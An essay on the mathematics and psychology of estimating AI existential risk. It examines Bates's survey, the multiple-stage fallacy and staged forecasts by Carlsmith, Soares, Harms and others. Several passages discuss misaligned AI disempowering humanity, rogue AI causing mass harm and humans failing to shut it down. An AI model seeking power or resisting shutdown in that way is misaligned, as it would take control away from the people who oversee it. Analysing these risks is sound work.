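
People are often unsure what credence a premise deserves. A forecaster may think two premises each deserve a credence of either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, depending on facts nobody has yet established. If the facts behind the two premises are independent, there are four equally likely combinations.

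| First premise | Second premise | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The mean of the four products is 25%, but the median is only 9%. In three of the four cases, the forecaster would put the risk below 10% after learning the facts. Before learning them, 25% is still the correct estimate, because the risk in the fourth case is high enough to raise the mean to that level.

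If the same facts settle both premises, so that they deserve 10% together or 90% together, only the first and last rows remain, and the mean rises to 41%. If the premises move in opposite directions, only the middle rows remain, and it falls to 9%. In each version the forecaster gives each premise 50% on average. The difference comes from the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

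mean of the product = product of the means + covariance

Here the product of the means is 25%, and the covariance is 16 percentage points if the credences move together, zero if they are independent, and minus 16 points if they move in opposite directions. When the premises are independent, uncertainty about their credences doesn't change the mean of the product, but it spreads out the possible answers and pulls the median below the mean. Longer chains widen these gaps in relative terms. With four such premises, the independent mean is about 6%, the median is 0.8%, and the mean if all four move together is 33%.

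### How a survey produced an estimate of 1.6%

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) used this spread to argue that most people who worry about AI overestimate the danger. Bates entered the essay in a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that wanted to test its views on AI. The Future Fund put the chance of a catastrophe at 15%, given that somebody builds AGI.

Bates borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that humans have found no sign of alien civilisations although plausible estimates predict many. The three argued that the average number of civilisations can be large even if there are probably none. If a coin toss decided whether the universe contained ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

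To apply the method to AI, Bates surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises, but assumed that somebody would invent AGI and added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately order an AI to cause a catastrophe.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Average answer |
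|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build at first | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

These averages multiply to 18.7%. When respondents estimated the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. Both figures were higher for the self-described experts, at 29.6% and 39.1%. Most of the difference came from the fifth step, to which they gave 75.9%.

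Bates then had a computer pick an answer to each of the six questions from a different, randomly chosen respondent and multiply the answers. After 5,000 rounds, just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. One low answer does make the whole product low, and later answers can't raise it because none can exceed 100%.

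The headline figure of 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds of Bates's 5,000 products. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so a probability of 80% has odds of 4. We multiply the 5,000 odds together, take the 5,000th root, and convert the result back into a probability. The same method gives 13% for the four products in the small table above, between their median of 9% and their mean of 25%. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 products was about 9.7%, six times the headline figure.

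### Where the fall from 18.7% comes from

Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% has causes other than uncertainty, though Bates describes the two figures as the results of ignoring and including it. The mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means, so random sampling can't lower the mean. When Bates later multiplied the ordinary means of the six sets of answers without sampling, the result was 9.74%, almost exactly the mean of the 5,000 products.

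The 18.7% was higher because Bates had also used the geometric mean of odds for the individual questions, and this method gives extreme answers a lot of weight. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, the ordinary mean is 83% and the geometric mean of odds is 99%. Near-certain answers to single questions therefore raised the starting figure. The same method lowered the final figure because many of the final products were close to zero.

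Mixing different people's answers also had an effect. One reader of the essay imagined two forecasters, one who gives all six steps 10% and another who gives them all 99%. Multiplying each forecaster's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we shuffle their answers, each step averages 54.5%, and the mean product is only 2.6%. The shuffling creates many imaginary forecasters who give some steps 10% and others 99%, which neither real forecaster does.

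The survey shows a milder version of this. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the mean of the products was 17.3%, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%. Respondents who gave high answers to one question must have tended to give high answers to others, and shuffling removed that pattern and cut the mean almost in half. The comparison is approximate because some people skipped questions. Bates called correlation a serious weakness of the method in the essay, but found only modest correlations between the answers and thought the general shape of the results would hold.

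Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that the essay had won a third prize of $25,000 in a later contest, while noting that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. In the discussion below Schukraft's announcement, Jaime Sevilla, who generally defends the geometric mean of odds, identified independence between the steps as the core problem. Sevilla would have worked out each forecaster's total first and averaged only the totals. On this survey that gives the 2.3%. But the respondents' direct answers to the overall question, averaged in the same way, came to 23.2%, ten times as much. The respondents' step-by-step answers and their overall answers cannot both be a good guide to what they believed. (Whether dividing a forecast into steps biases the answer is a separate question.)

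A few extreme answers also strongly affected the result. When a reader asked what would happen without them, Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The distribution still leaned towards low risks, but much less of it was close to zero.

### Which average to bet on

Readers objected most often to the use of 1.6% as a probability. In a simpler example, you win a gamble only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds is 9%. Suppose you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. Over many such gambles, each with a newly chosen second coin, you would win a quarter of the time and gain an average of $5 per gamble. If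 you relied on the 9%, you would expect to lose $11 and would turn down a good bet.

The same holds for any decision that weighs the probability of a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it. If a funder accepts that the 5,000 products represent equally likely levels of risk, it should act on 9.7%. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the contest results, thought this should have been the headline number. Bates added a footnote defending the geometric mean on the grounds that the Future Fund had asked for fair betting odds, but withdrew it after readers questioned it.

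Sevilla's defence of the geometric mean applies to a different task, combining several people's forecasts of one event. Sevilla argued that it has scored better than the ordinary mean when forecasts are compared with real outcomes. The ordinary mean also gives a lone pessimist a lot of influence, because if one of ten experts gives 90%, the group's figure can't be lower than 9%. These reasons for pooling opinions with the geometric mean don't justify using it for a gamble when we already accept the possible chances and the weights on them.

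The 5,000 products are probably not levels of risk in this sense. Each respondent gave a single number for each question, so the survey would record the same 50% for someone who thinks the matter is as random as a coin toss and for someone who thinks the true figure is either 1% or 99% but can't tell which. Bates used disagreement between people as a substitute for the uncertainty within each person's view, so even though half of the products fall below 3%, this does not show that the world has a 50% chance of being that safe.

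The comparison with aliens has a similar weakness. A number of civilisations and the probability that there are none are different quantities, as Ted Sanders pointed out in the same discussion, and both can be high. In the AI calculation, the varying quantity is already a probability, so averaging it gives another probability of the same event. Sanders at first thought the averaging was a sleight of hand. After rereading the essay, he accepted that Bates was combining survey answers, and he finally agreed with Sevilla that the independence assumption was the greater error.

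Bates replied that the argument about averages missed the main point, that no single number can replace the distribution. Humans may have 1.97 legs on average, but a shop would not sell many trousers with 1.97 legs. Bates also described a house whose yearly chance of fire is 50% if a careless electrician named Smith did the wiring, and 1% otherwise. An owner who thinks there is an 18% chance that Smith did it would estimate the risk at about 10%. But the actual risk is either 50% or 1%, so the owner would benefit from finding out who the electrician was.

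An example with invented prices shows how far this reply succeeds. Suppose a fire would cost $300,000, rewiring costs $20,000, and only the next year matters. If Smith did the work, rewiring prevents an expected loss of $147,000. Without knowing who did it, the owner should expect rewiring to save 18% of that, about $26,000, and should go ahead. A $500 inspection would let the owner rewire only when necessary, at an average cost of $4,100, including the inspection, instead of $20,000. The mean risk was enough to justify rewiring, but the owner needs the distribution to know that the inspection is worth paying for. Bates's recommendation that funders spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low therefore doesn't rely on the 1.6%, though it assumes there is something to find out, which the survey can't establish.

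### When the order of events matters

Bates's results also depend on Carlsmith's steps being the right ones. In a second essay, in 2023, Bates argued that people who estimate AI risk spend too much effort on a model's numbers and too little on its structure, and gave timing as an example. Carlsmith considers whether each step will happen but does not model when, and a catastrophe can be averted because something else, such as a reliable method of making AI safe, comes first.

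In the same survey, the median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median date for solving the alignment problem was 2060. The solution could still come first, despite its later median, because both dates are spread over a range. In an invented example, the catastrophe comes in 2040, 2055 or 2070 and the solution in 2045, 2060 or 2090, with all nine pairs equally likely. The median date for the solution is five years after the median date for the catastrophe, but the solution comes first in three of the nine pairs.

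Bates modelled whether a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment or an unrelated disaster would come first, drawing the dates at random from the survey. Bates fixed the probability of each step at its mean so that only the structure changed. The second essay therefore starts from 9.8%, close to the 9.7% that critics had preferred to the 1.6%. In the new model the risk fell to 6.7%, a drop of about a third. At one point the essay calls this a 30% increase, but its own figures show a decrease.

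In some of the futures that the model no longer counts, a nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship comes first, so the fall is not all good news. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the danger completely, which Bates acknowledged was probably unrealistic. A series of partial successes might reduce the risk sooner, or might never remove it entirely.

Other changes to the structure would raise the estimate. Bates noted in the first essay that Carlsmith's model, as used there, covers only one AGI, although containing one system does not mean people will contain the next. If developers build ten systems and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 40%. If the ten share the same strengths and flaws, so that either all cause a catastrophe or none does, the chance stays at 5%. If at most one would cause a catastrophe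 in any possible future, it is 50%.

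## Does dividing a forecast into stages make the answer too low?

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver divided the contest into six stages, from the crowded early months to the party convention, and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would survive the other two, but the odds on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied 74%. Trump won the nomination.

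The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, treated Carlsmith's 5% forecast as an example of a common mistake. He thinks people can make almost any event look improbable by listing the stages that lead to it, giving each one a probability and multiplying them. If he is right, the 5% may well be too low, as Carlsmith's own warnings about long chains suggest.

### The errors Yudkowsky named

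Yudkowsky's main complaint is about conditional probabilities. He suspected that Silver had estimated Trump's chances in the last two stages by picturing Trump as he seemed in August 2015, instead of a Trump who had already survived four stages. Even forecasters who know they should condition on the earlier stages may not adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes people's minds less than seeing it happen.

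An invented example shows how large the adjustment can be. A forecaster pictures 1,000 futures. In 100 of them, Republican voters like Trump far more than the experts realise, and he has a 90% chance of surviving each stage. In the other 900, his chance is 45% per stage. Overall, he has about a 50% chance of surviving the first stage, which matches Silver's figure. He survives the first four stages in about 103 futures, and in 61 of those he survives the last two as well. The forecaster should therefore say that if Trump survives the first four stages, he has a 59% chance of surviving the last two, and that his chance of surviving all six is 6%.

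People also forget that an event can happen without all the listed stages, although Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case. They also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale. The markets' 74% implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky remarked that such numbers would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. Longer lists require even more extreme numbers. If an event is 90% likely and we divide it into 20 steps, each step needs a conditional probability of about 99.5%. A cautious person who gives each step 95% gets 36%. Someone who wants a low answer can also keep adding steps.

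One reader objected that people are more often too confident than too cautious. But caution about each step can produce a very confident forecast overall. Someone who gives each of ten necessary steps a 50% chance is 99.9% sure the event won't happen.

### How much was wrong with Silver's forecast?

Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2% was a mistake, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Yudkowsky accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015, but objected to the 25% that Silver's method implied for the last two stages. Even comparing that 25% with the market odds in March isn't quite fair, because by then traders knew not only that Trump had survived four stages but also how large his lead was and which rivals remained.

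Correcting only the last two stages would still have left the forecast too low. If we replace Silver's combined 25% for those stages with 74% and leave the other four at 50% each, the total rises from 1.6% to 4.6%. Silver later wrote, in a self-criticism quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Even with the 74%, the first four stages would have needed to average about 61% to 67% to reach that range, so by Silver's later standard his early numbers were too low as well.

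In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), Sam Wang, who ran a rival forecasting site, agreed with one of Silver's explanations, that he had not built a real statistical model. Wang thought the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them. On this account, the forecast went wrong because its six numbers were guesses, and a single guess about the whole contest might have been just as bad.

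### Kaufman's defence

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman estimating the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) answered each charge.

A footnote in the original post explained that his probabilities were conditional. Each was the chance that something would go wrong if nothing earlier on the list had. For example, his figure for the cryonics organisation going out of business covered only futures in which society had not collapsed. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprises in a row and then reason as if they had happened, and he saw this as a reason to take such forecasts less seriously. But he had tried to do it when he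 judged that simulating his brain was unlikely to prove too expensive, because a society able to do it would probably have very cheap computers.

Kaufman had left out other routes to revival because he found none likely enough to matter. He gave future doctors less than a 0.1% chance of repairing the frozen body itself, because the chemicals that protect it during freezing are so toxic. He admitted to a problem with middling probabilities in his first version, which had so many catch-all categories that failure for "other reasons" came to 75%. He had corrected this in a follow-up. He also denied having a motive to list extra stages, because he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided before doing the calculation what probability would persuade him to sign up.

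Kaufman's footnote addresses the objection that he multiplied unconditional probabilities, but it can't show that he adjusted them enough for the success of earlier stages. A reader of Yudkowsky's post noted that Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If both did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and successful, and that would make most of the later problems less likely too. Kaufman would have had to consider explanations like this for about 30 probabilities.

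Kaufman also defended the method in general, arguing that two alleged failures are little evidence of how often it works. Businesses use it to predict how many people will complete a conversion funnel, the series of steps that leads to a purchase. If 10% of the people who see an advertisement click on it, 20% of those put something in their basket, and half of those pay, then 1% of viewers become customers. Kaufman wrote that such estimates do pretty well, and much better than estimating the overall rate directly. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters divided forecasts into stages all the time.

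Funnels work well partly because a shop can measure the last conditional probability by counting how many people with full baskets go on to pay. Forecasters can't count worlds in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, so they have to imagine them. The tournament is a closer comparison, but we can't tell from one participant's recollection whether the forecasters did better with stages than they would have without them.

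### Correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that forecasters underestimate how closely premises are connected, even when they try to condition on the earlier ones. People's credences come partly from general beliefs about the world. For example, someone who thinks that societies rarely resist strong incentives will expect developers to have good reasons to build APS systems, and will also expect them to deploy unsafe ones. Someone who doubts both claims can easily suppose that the first is true, but will find it harder to give up the general belief behind that doubt when judging the second.

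The post adds that people often estimate AI risk because they disagree with someone else about it. If three premises that we called unlikely come true, the people who expected them probably understand something we don't, and we should move towards their answers on the remaining premises even if we can't follow their reasoning. Similarly, a trader who has already lost money betting against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing.

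A theorem about logical inductors, which are mathematical models of an ideal reasoner, supports the same point. If a simple enough procedure generates an endless series of true statements, the reasoner's credence in the next one, supposing all the earlier ones, approaches 100%. The theorem concerns the long run, so it doesn't show how much to raise our credence in the next premise after supposing five.

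The post's evidence comes from people who reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own credences for his six premises. For each of the 15 pairs of premises, the author checked whether reviewers who gave a higher credence to one premise also tended to give a higher credence to the other. Thirteen of the 15 correlations were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely and independent of one another, at least 13 would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

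The author tells readers to put almost no trust in this result. The correlations aren't independent, since they all come from the same reviewers' answers. The author left out one anonymous reviewer and had to fill in five of Nate Soares's credences by splitting one 95% figure evenly across two premises and another across three. A reviewer who is close to 100% on so many premises tends to raise many of the correlations at once. The author also wondered whether they would have included the calculation in the post if it had contradicted the argument.

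Even a reliable correlation would not show that anyone's total was too low. Suppose one reviewer gives every premise 80% and another gives every premise 30%, and each correctly conditions every premise on the earlier ones. Their answers are correlated across premises, but neither reviewer has combined them incorrectly. The post's author reports seeing no good evidence that staged estimates are too low in practice.

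### What experiments show about combined events

People often overestimate the probability of a combination of events when they judge it as a whole. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI* reports that 85% of participants thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When participants rated the statements on a scale from 1 to 9 instead of ranking them, 82% still made the error.

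Wong, Cheng and Feldman repeated the experiment with 1,032 participants, publishing their plan before they collected data. They found the effect again for Linda but not for a second character, James, so it may depend on the details of the story.

In a 1973 study, Maya Bar-Hillel found a similar error in bets that involved no story. Participants could bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, putting each one back, from a bag that was 90% red, or on drawing a red marble in a single draw from a bag that was half red. Most preferred the seven draws, although that bet wins only 48% of the time.

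One explanation, according to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, is that people often take a weighted average of the separate probabilities instead of multiplying them. Averaging the probabilities of Silver's six stages gives 50%. Someone who judges a detailed story about an AI takeover as a whole might make the same mistake and greatly overestimate its probability. Writing out the steps and multiplying their probabilities is a way to correct this.

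### What experiments show about lists of possibilities

Other experiments show that the probabilities people give depend on which possibilities they are shown. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches. In one experiment, experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven branches that included the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. A second group saw the tree with three branches missing, and should have counted all the failures from those branches under "all other problems".

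*Fault trees* reports that people in such experiments are quite insensitive to missing branches, and that they consider a branch more important if it appears as two separate branches. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject adjusted better for the missing branches, but still not enough. These results support Yudkowsky's suspicion that forecasters give too little weight to routes they haven't listed.

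Tversky and Derek Koehler built a more general theory from findings of this kind. In *Support Theory* (1994), they reported that people judge a hypothesis more probable when someone spells out its parts, and less probable when someone spells out the parts of the alternative. The effect on an argument about AI therefore depends on which outcome is described in more detail. A catastrophe may seem less likely if a critic separately lists a treaty, a court ruling and a frightening accident as events that might stop a dangerous project, and more likely if another author lists several ways AI could seize power.

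Yes-or-no questions may also encourage answers near 50%. People who know little about a subject tend to divide their credence evenly among the possibilities a question brings to mind. They may start near 50% if asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week, but near 14% if asked which day will be the hottest, because they then think of seven possibilities instead of two. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a 2003 study of this effect and mostly confirmed its findings, though the effects were weaker. A list of six yes-or-no premises could similarly draw an unsure reader towards 50% on each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

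Listing the ways an outcome could happen can make it seem less likely than it is. Suppose an event can happen in five mutually exclusive ways, each with a 10% chance. The event is 50% likely, but someone who sees five small numbers may think it improbable. Psychologists call this the Unlikelihood Effect. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people with extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which an author gives moderate probabilities to many alternative routes, adds them correctly, and gets a total that is too high.

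None of these experiments compared staged and unstaged forecasts of real events. In Bates's survey of AI risk, people's direct estimates were about ten times their step-by-step estimates. Yudkowsky's critique suggests that the stages lowered the step-by-step estimates, while the Linda experiment suggests that the direct estimates were too high because people judged a whole story at once. The direct question may also have covered routes that the six steps left out. We would need to know the true risk to say which estimates were closer to it.

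### A staged estimate of AI risk

Yudkowsky's critique came up again in a 2026 exchange about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which he and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%. He listed five ways this might not happen and judged how likely each was, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

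| Way of avoiding the catastrophe | Chance that it works | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers develop better safety methods in time | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

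Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but did not think he was committing it, because he had conditioned on the earlier failures. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a candidate who gets through three stages will very likely get through the rest, while an AI that people have failed to align or shut down might still be unable to kill everyone.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also works, replied that Bentham's Bulldog had made all three of the main errors Yudkowsky described. His most specific charge was that Bentham's Bulldog had counted some of the same reasons for optimism twice. The second row of the table relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The third row covers the case where this has failed, but Bentham's Bulldog's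 reasons for optimism in that row included directing the AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments.

Harms suggested merging the two rows and giving the result 91%. This leaves the total unchanged, since a 30% chance of failure followed by another 30% is the same as a single 9% chance. Merging would change the total only if someone who counted each reason once gave a different figure. At 80%, for example, the total would rise from 2.6% to 5.8%.

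In the comments on Harms's reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reader argued that "RLHF" was shorthand for current safety methods in general. Harms conceded that he had read the term too narrowly. The broader reading weakens some of his objections to the 70% in the second row, but it makes the double counting harder to avoid, because the second row then covers more of the methods that reappear in the third.

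Harms also listed routes to disaster that the forecast left out, including deliberate misuse, a single power-hungry system among many safe ones, and a gradual loss of human influence. Bentham's Bulldog had already given a separate estimate of about 8% for AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. So his 2.6% did not cover every AI catastrophe, though it is less clear whether either figure includes a gradual, unintended loss of human influence.

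Harms's remaining objection was that Bentham's Bulldog had taken an "outside view" of each step, which roughly means judging it by how uncertain such claims usually are instead of by its details. Harms gave a deliberately absurd example. If we need to survive AI in each of the next 100 years, and we put the chance at 99% for each year because that sounds reasonable, then AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone. The example shows that a small risk at each stage becomes a large one over 100 stages, but not that 70% or 60% was wrong in the five-stage estimate. To argue that, Harms had to discuss training methods and politics.

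In doing so, Harms used the same method. For a near miss to save humanity, he wrote, an AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, join forces, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, the chance of meeting all five conditions is about one in three, and Harms called the original 60% "insanely overconfident". Using one in three in the fourth row would make the total about 4%. But Yudkowsky's warning about conditioning applies here too. People who had noticed the danger, united against it and won would probably be determined to prevent a repeat, so the probability of a ban at that stage may be higher than 80%.

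Harms would have preferred two stages, the first asking whether humanity builds superintelligence and the second whether things turn out well if it does. This avoids counting the same reason twice in neighbouring stages, but as Carlsmith warned, a broad premise can include several conditions without stating them.

Readers can check whether an author has defined the credences as conditional, whether the same reason supports two stages, and whether the total leaves out a route that the conclusion is supposed to cover. They can't tell whether Bentham's Bulldog fully imagined a world in which ordinary training had failed, or whether caution pulled his 70% towards the middle. An author's motive for adding stages is just as hard to establish. Silver's forecast was easier to examine because four of his stages had passed within eight months. To find out whether people generally adjust too little,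 researchers could collect conditional forecasts on many questions, wait for the early stages to pass, and then compare the forecasts with how often the later stages followed.

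## Does it matter whether the premises describe disaster or survival?

Carlsmith's premises describe steps towards a catastrophe, while Bentham's Bulldog lists ways of avoiding one, but the two arguments have the same structure. If a catastrophe needs A, B and C all to be true, humanity avoids it if any one of them is false. Anyone can restate a conjunctive argument for disaster as a disjunctive argument for safety, and a disjunctive argument for disaster as a conjunctive one for safety. Restating the argument can't change the probability of disaster. Someone who assigns a 50% probability to each of three steps to disaster, given the earlier ones, must put the risk at 12.5% and the chance of safety at 87.5%.

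Claiming that survival needs three things to go right is different from claiming that disaster needs three things to go wrong. If each thing survival needs gets 50%, the chance of survival is 12.5% and the risk is 87.5%. But a reader with little idea about any of the steps may well answer 50% for each of them under either claim. Soares made this point in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a reply to the 2021 report. He wrote that being "reasonably uncertain" about each of n necessary steps pushes the product towards 1 in 2ⁿ. With six steps at 50% each, the risk is about 1.6% if disaster needs all six, and about 98.4% if survival does.

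Soares was therefore unimpressed that Carlsmith had reworded his premises as ways of avoiding a catastrophe and got a 95% chance of avoiding one. Carlsmith replied that he had meant the rewording to help people who think it virtuous to give low probabilities to any claim. But the reworded argument still requires several failures for a disaster and only one success for safety. Soares wanted him to write a separate argument in which survival needs several successes, and then to reconcile the two.

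As an illustration, Soares suggested that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to 22.5%. Soares said these weren't his own numbers. Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. For instance, a research community that isn't especially competent might still solve an easy problem.

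### Soares's numbers for Carlsmith's premises

Soares also gave his own credences for the three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones | 35% | 95% |
| Deployed unsafe ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% |

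Carlsmith and Soares used the same conjunctive premises, so the form of the argument doesn't guarantee a low probability. If the form misled Carlsmith, it affected the credences he chose. The comparison isn't exact, because Soares had in mind a scarier class of systems than Carlsmith's definition covers.

Soares expected developers to deploy systems that didn't even look safe, perhaps because a government had already deployed a copy recklessly. Alignment would only have to be too difficult to finish after the first team built a sufficiently capable system and before somebody decided to deploy one, so it would not have to be extraordinarily difficult. He also thought a useful warning was unlikely, because few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone. He predicted that people would waste any warning they did get, as he thought they had wasted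 the coronavirus pandemic.

Carlsmith expected a much stronger reaction to some disasters. If a rogue AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that this might change people's minds, but he thought it improbable that a failure would be that large and still stop short of extinction.

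He thought 77% was a little too low, partly because catastrophes could happen without all three premises. He also guessed that using Carlsmith's six premises would give him a lower number, and it did. His credences of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% multiply to 69%. He took this as a sign that his later credences weren't extreme enough. Carlsmith's total had risen slightly, from 4.6% with three premises to 5.1% with six, so extra premises don't always lower an estimate.

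Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require several things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, he thought it right to break the prediction into parts and multiply their probabilities, although winning the lottery should make you begin to suspect that the person knows something. If one fact would make several premises true, Carlsmith would make that fact a premise. In Trump's case, it might have been that he was a very effective campaigner. Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had chosen the wrong form for survival.

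### A long list of things that must go right

Soares's post *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) gives a fuller version of his case. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AGI within our lifetimes above 90%, and lists the conditions he thinks humanity must meet to avoid it. Some workable plan for using AGI to prevent disaster has to exist, a leading organisation has to adopt it, and governments must not get in the way. Alignment researchers have to notice every lethal problem in time to solve it. Inside the organisation, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, and staff must not leak the technology. Soares calls the argument disjunctive because failing to meet almost any one of these conditions could be enough for ruin.

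He acknowledged that he couldn't simply multiply the chances of success, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that humanity becomes highly competent about AI, in which case each of ten necessary conditions has a 99% chance of being met. Otherwise each has a 60% chance. The chance of survival is then 19%, and almost all of it comes from the futures in which humanity is competent. Each condition is about 68% likely overall, so treating the ten as independent would give only a 2% chance of survival. Ten more conditions of the same kind would lower the 19% only to 16%.

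Soares made the same point without numbers. However many problems he listed, his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about human competence. He expected little improvement, so his estimate stayed low. The list therefore matters less to his conclusion than it first appears, and a critic would do better to dispute his view of human competence than individual items. He also noted that some items can substitute for others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

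A commenter, titotal, objected that the post never states an essential premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human brains did not evolve to do science and are poor at it. As a hint of how far machines could surpass them, he cited AlphaGo Zero, which played against itself for about 72 hours and surpassed the level of Go that humans had reached over 2,500 years. His reply gives readers a reason to accept the premise, but they still have to judge how likely it is.

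### Surviving until a date and reaching safety

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, had a related complaint. Carlsmith asks whether a catastrophe will happen by 2070, but Lifland would rather ask whether humanity will reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. One such state might combine an agreement to slow AI development with safe AI systems that monitor for dangerous ones.

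Lifland thought Carlsmith's question leads people to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would take over. A lasting solution has to stop every developer from deploying a dangerous system, including developers who enter the field later. If that is difficult, some of Carlsmith's premises may deserve very high credences, which people hesitate to give. Lifland's credences in the six premises multiplied to 30%, and Lifland put the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35% to 40%.

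Carlsmith objected that judging whether humanity reaches an ideal future would require considering misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland agreed that those were outside the report's scope, but replied that a state can be stable without being ideal. Carlsmith accepted that it matters whether humanity reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that would disempower humanity.

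Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe until 2070 and a 60% chance of reaching lasting safety by then. In the remaining 30% of futures, the danger continues. If half of those futures eventually end in catastrophe, the risk is 10% by 2070 but 25% in the long run.

### Four ways humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) start from the claims that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They describe four kinds of future, each covering a few thousand years, in which one of these claims is false.

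In a *technical plateau*, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity. The three philosophers doubt this will happen because of the progress AI has already made and the money and talent behind it.

In a *cultural plateau*, humanity bans AI research. But each country and company gains by continuing while others stop, and the ban would have to last. An accident might persuade people to agree to a ban, but the small accidents that are likely may not persuade anybody, and one big enough to do so is less likely.

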